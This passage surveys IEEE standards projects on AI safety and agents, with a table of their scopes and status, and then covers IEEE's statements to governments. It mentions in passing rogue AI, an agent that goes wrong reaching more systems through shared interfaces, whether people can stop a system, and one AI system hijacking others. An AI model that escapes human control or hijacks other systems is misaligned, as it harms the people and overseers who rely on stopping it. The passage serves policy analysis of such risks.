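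The table compares P3395 and P3396 with some newer projects. The drafting stages come from IEEE SA's *IEEE Computer Society/Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)*, as it stood in October 2026.

| Project | Subject | Approved | Status in late 2026 | Loss of control or large-scale harm in the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3395 | Safeguards for AI models | September 2023 | Drafting | Rogue AI and malicious use |
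| P3396 | Evaluating AI risk and safety | September 2023 | Drafting | Neither named |
| P3462 | Child safety in generative models | March 2024 | On the agenda for final review | Neither named |
| P3511 | Managing the risks of generative AI | December 2024 | Drafting | Neither named |
| P3709 | Framework for AI agents | September 2025 | Open | Neither named |
| P3777 | Benchmarks for AI agents | December 2025 | Open | Neither named |
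| P3953 | Safe and reliable chatbots | February 2026 | Open | Risks to society, but not criminal misuse |

P3953, IEEE SA's *Standard for Safety, Reliability, and Explainable Deployment of User-Facing Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, deals most directly with the safety of language models that people talk to. It describes ways to "bound" a model so that it behaves predictably, and procedures for users in a crisis. These bounds are mostly what the AGI committee would have called fail-safes, because they restrict a model after training. The project excludes criminal uses of a model, such as launching cyberattacks or making weapons, so it leaves out some of the most likely routes to large-scale harm.

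P3511 has a different limitation. According to IEEE SA's *Standard for Risk Management Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, it concerns risks "faced by organizations". A company that read this strictly might consider harm to outsiders only if it could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or lost business.

IEEE SA's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* has a short, mainly commercial scope. P3777 may be more useful for safety, since IEEE suggests measuring agents' robustness and ethical compliance as well as their efficiency. Another project, P3426, would measure large models' abilities using an approach partly inspired by human IQ tests. A review board could use such a measure to decide when a model had improved enough to need another review.

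Several projects deal with how agents connect to people and other systems. P3394 covers communication between agents, applications and people, and in October 2026 IEEE was inviting people to join its balloting group. IEEE says a project on industrial agents aims to make their access to tools and data secure and "auditable". If every command from an agent passes through a standard interface, a company can record the commands there and block dangerous ones. But common interfaces also let an agent reach more systems, so an agent that goes wrong could do more damage. A March 2026 project on directories of agents, called registries, includes ways to detect malicious entries but excludes scoring how trustworthy an agent is.

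Many of the other projects are for particular industries. In October 2025, IEEE's project committee recommended a batch that includes projects on robot agents in factories and on using reinforcement learning to manage electric power (IEEE SA, 2025). Electric power is the kind of critical infrastructure that worried Cortês and colleagues.

IEEE has also finished IEEE 2863, a recommended practice on how organisations should govern AI, which the board approved in June 2026. IEEE addresses it to an organisation's own governing body, whereas the AGI committee wanted impartial experts to oversee ambitious projects. In the same month the board approved P8000.1, a project on scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems. IEEE says the criteria include safety and human oversight, so the project could eventually cover whether people can stop a system.

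The IEEE 7009 working group's new project, P7009.1, is an official standards project. Membership in the group does not give members' other work the same status. Marie Farrell and Matt Luckcuck, who helped write the 2021 progress paper on P7009, also contributed to the 2026 workshop report on autonomous systems described earlier. The report's advice on drones and robotic arms would need an approved project and a successful ballot to become an IEEE standard.

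### What IEEE has told governments

A statement by one part of IEEE is not necessarily the position of the whole organisation. IEEE's *About The Global Policy Caucus* explains that the Board of Directors approves position statements on behalf of all members. Other parts of IEEE may issue policy statements within their own fields if they do not contradict an approved position.

In July 2025, the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance Includes Impactful Contributions* presented its portfolio of more than 100 AI-related standards, along with training and certification, as a way to fill gaps in AI governance. This does not commit IEEE to a view on superintelligence.

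The 2024 letter to USAID describes the dangers in more detail. IEEE-USA listed "hostile adversarial machine behavior" among the risks to human safety and warned that malicious programs could cause one AI system to hijack others. It said such problems could create enormous security risks "even without willful intention on the part of humans". This is fairly close to the AGI committee's concern about unintended harm, although the letter treats it as a security problem and recommends testing models before deployment.

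The letter does not discuss AGI or superintelligence, but it links to the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* and to Version 2, which contains the AGI chapter.
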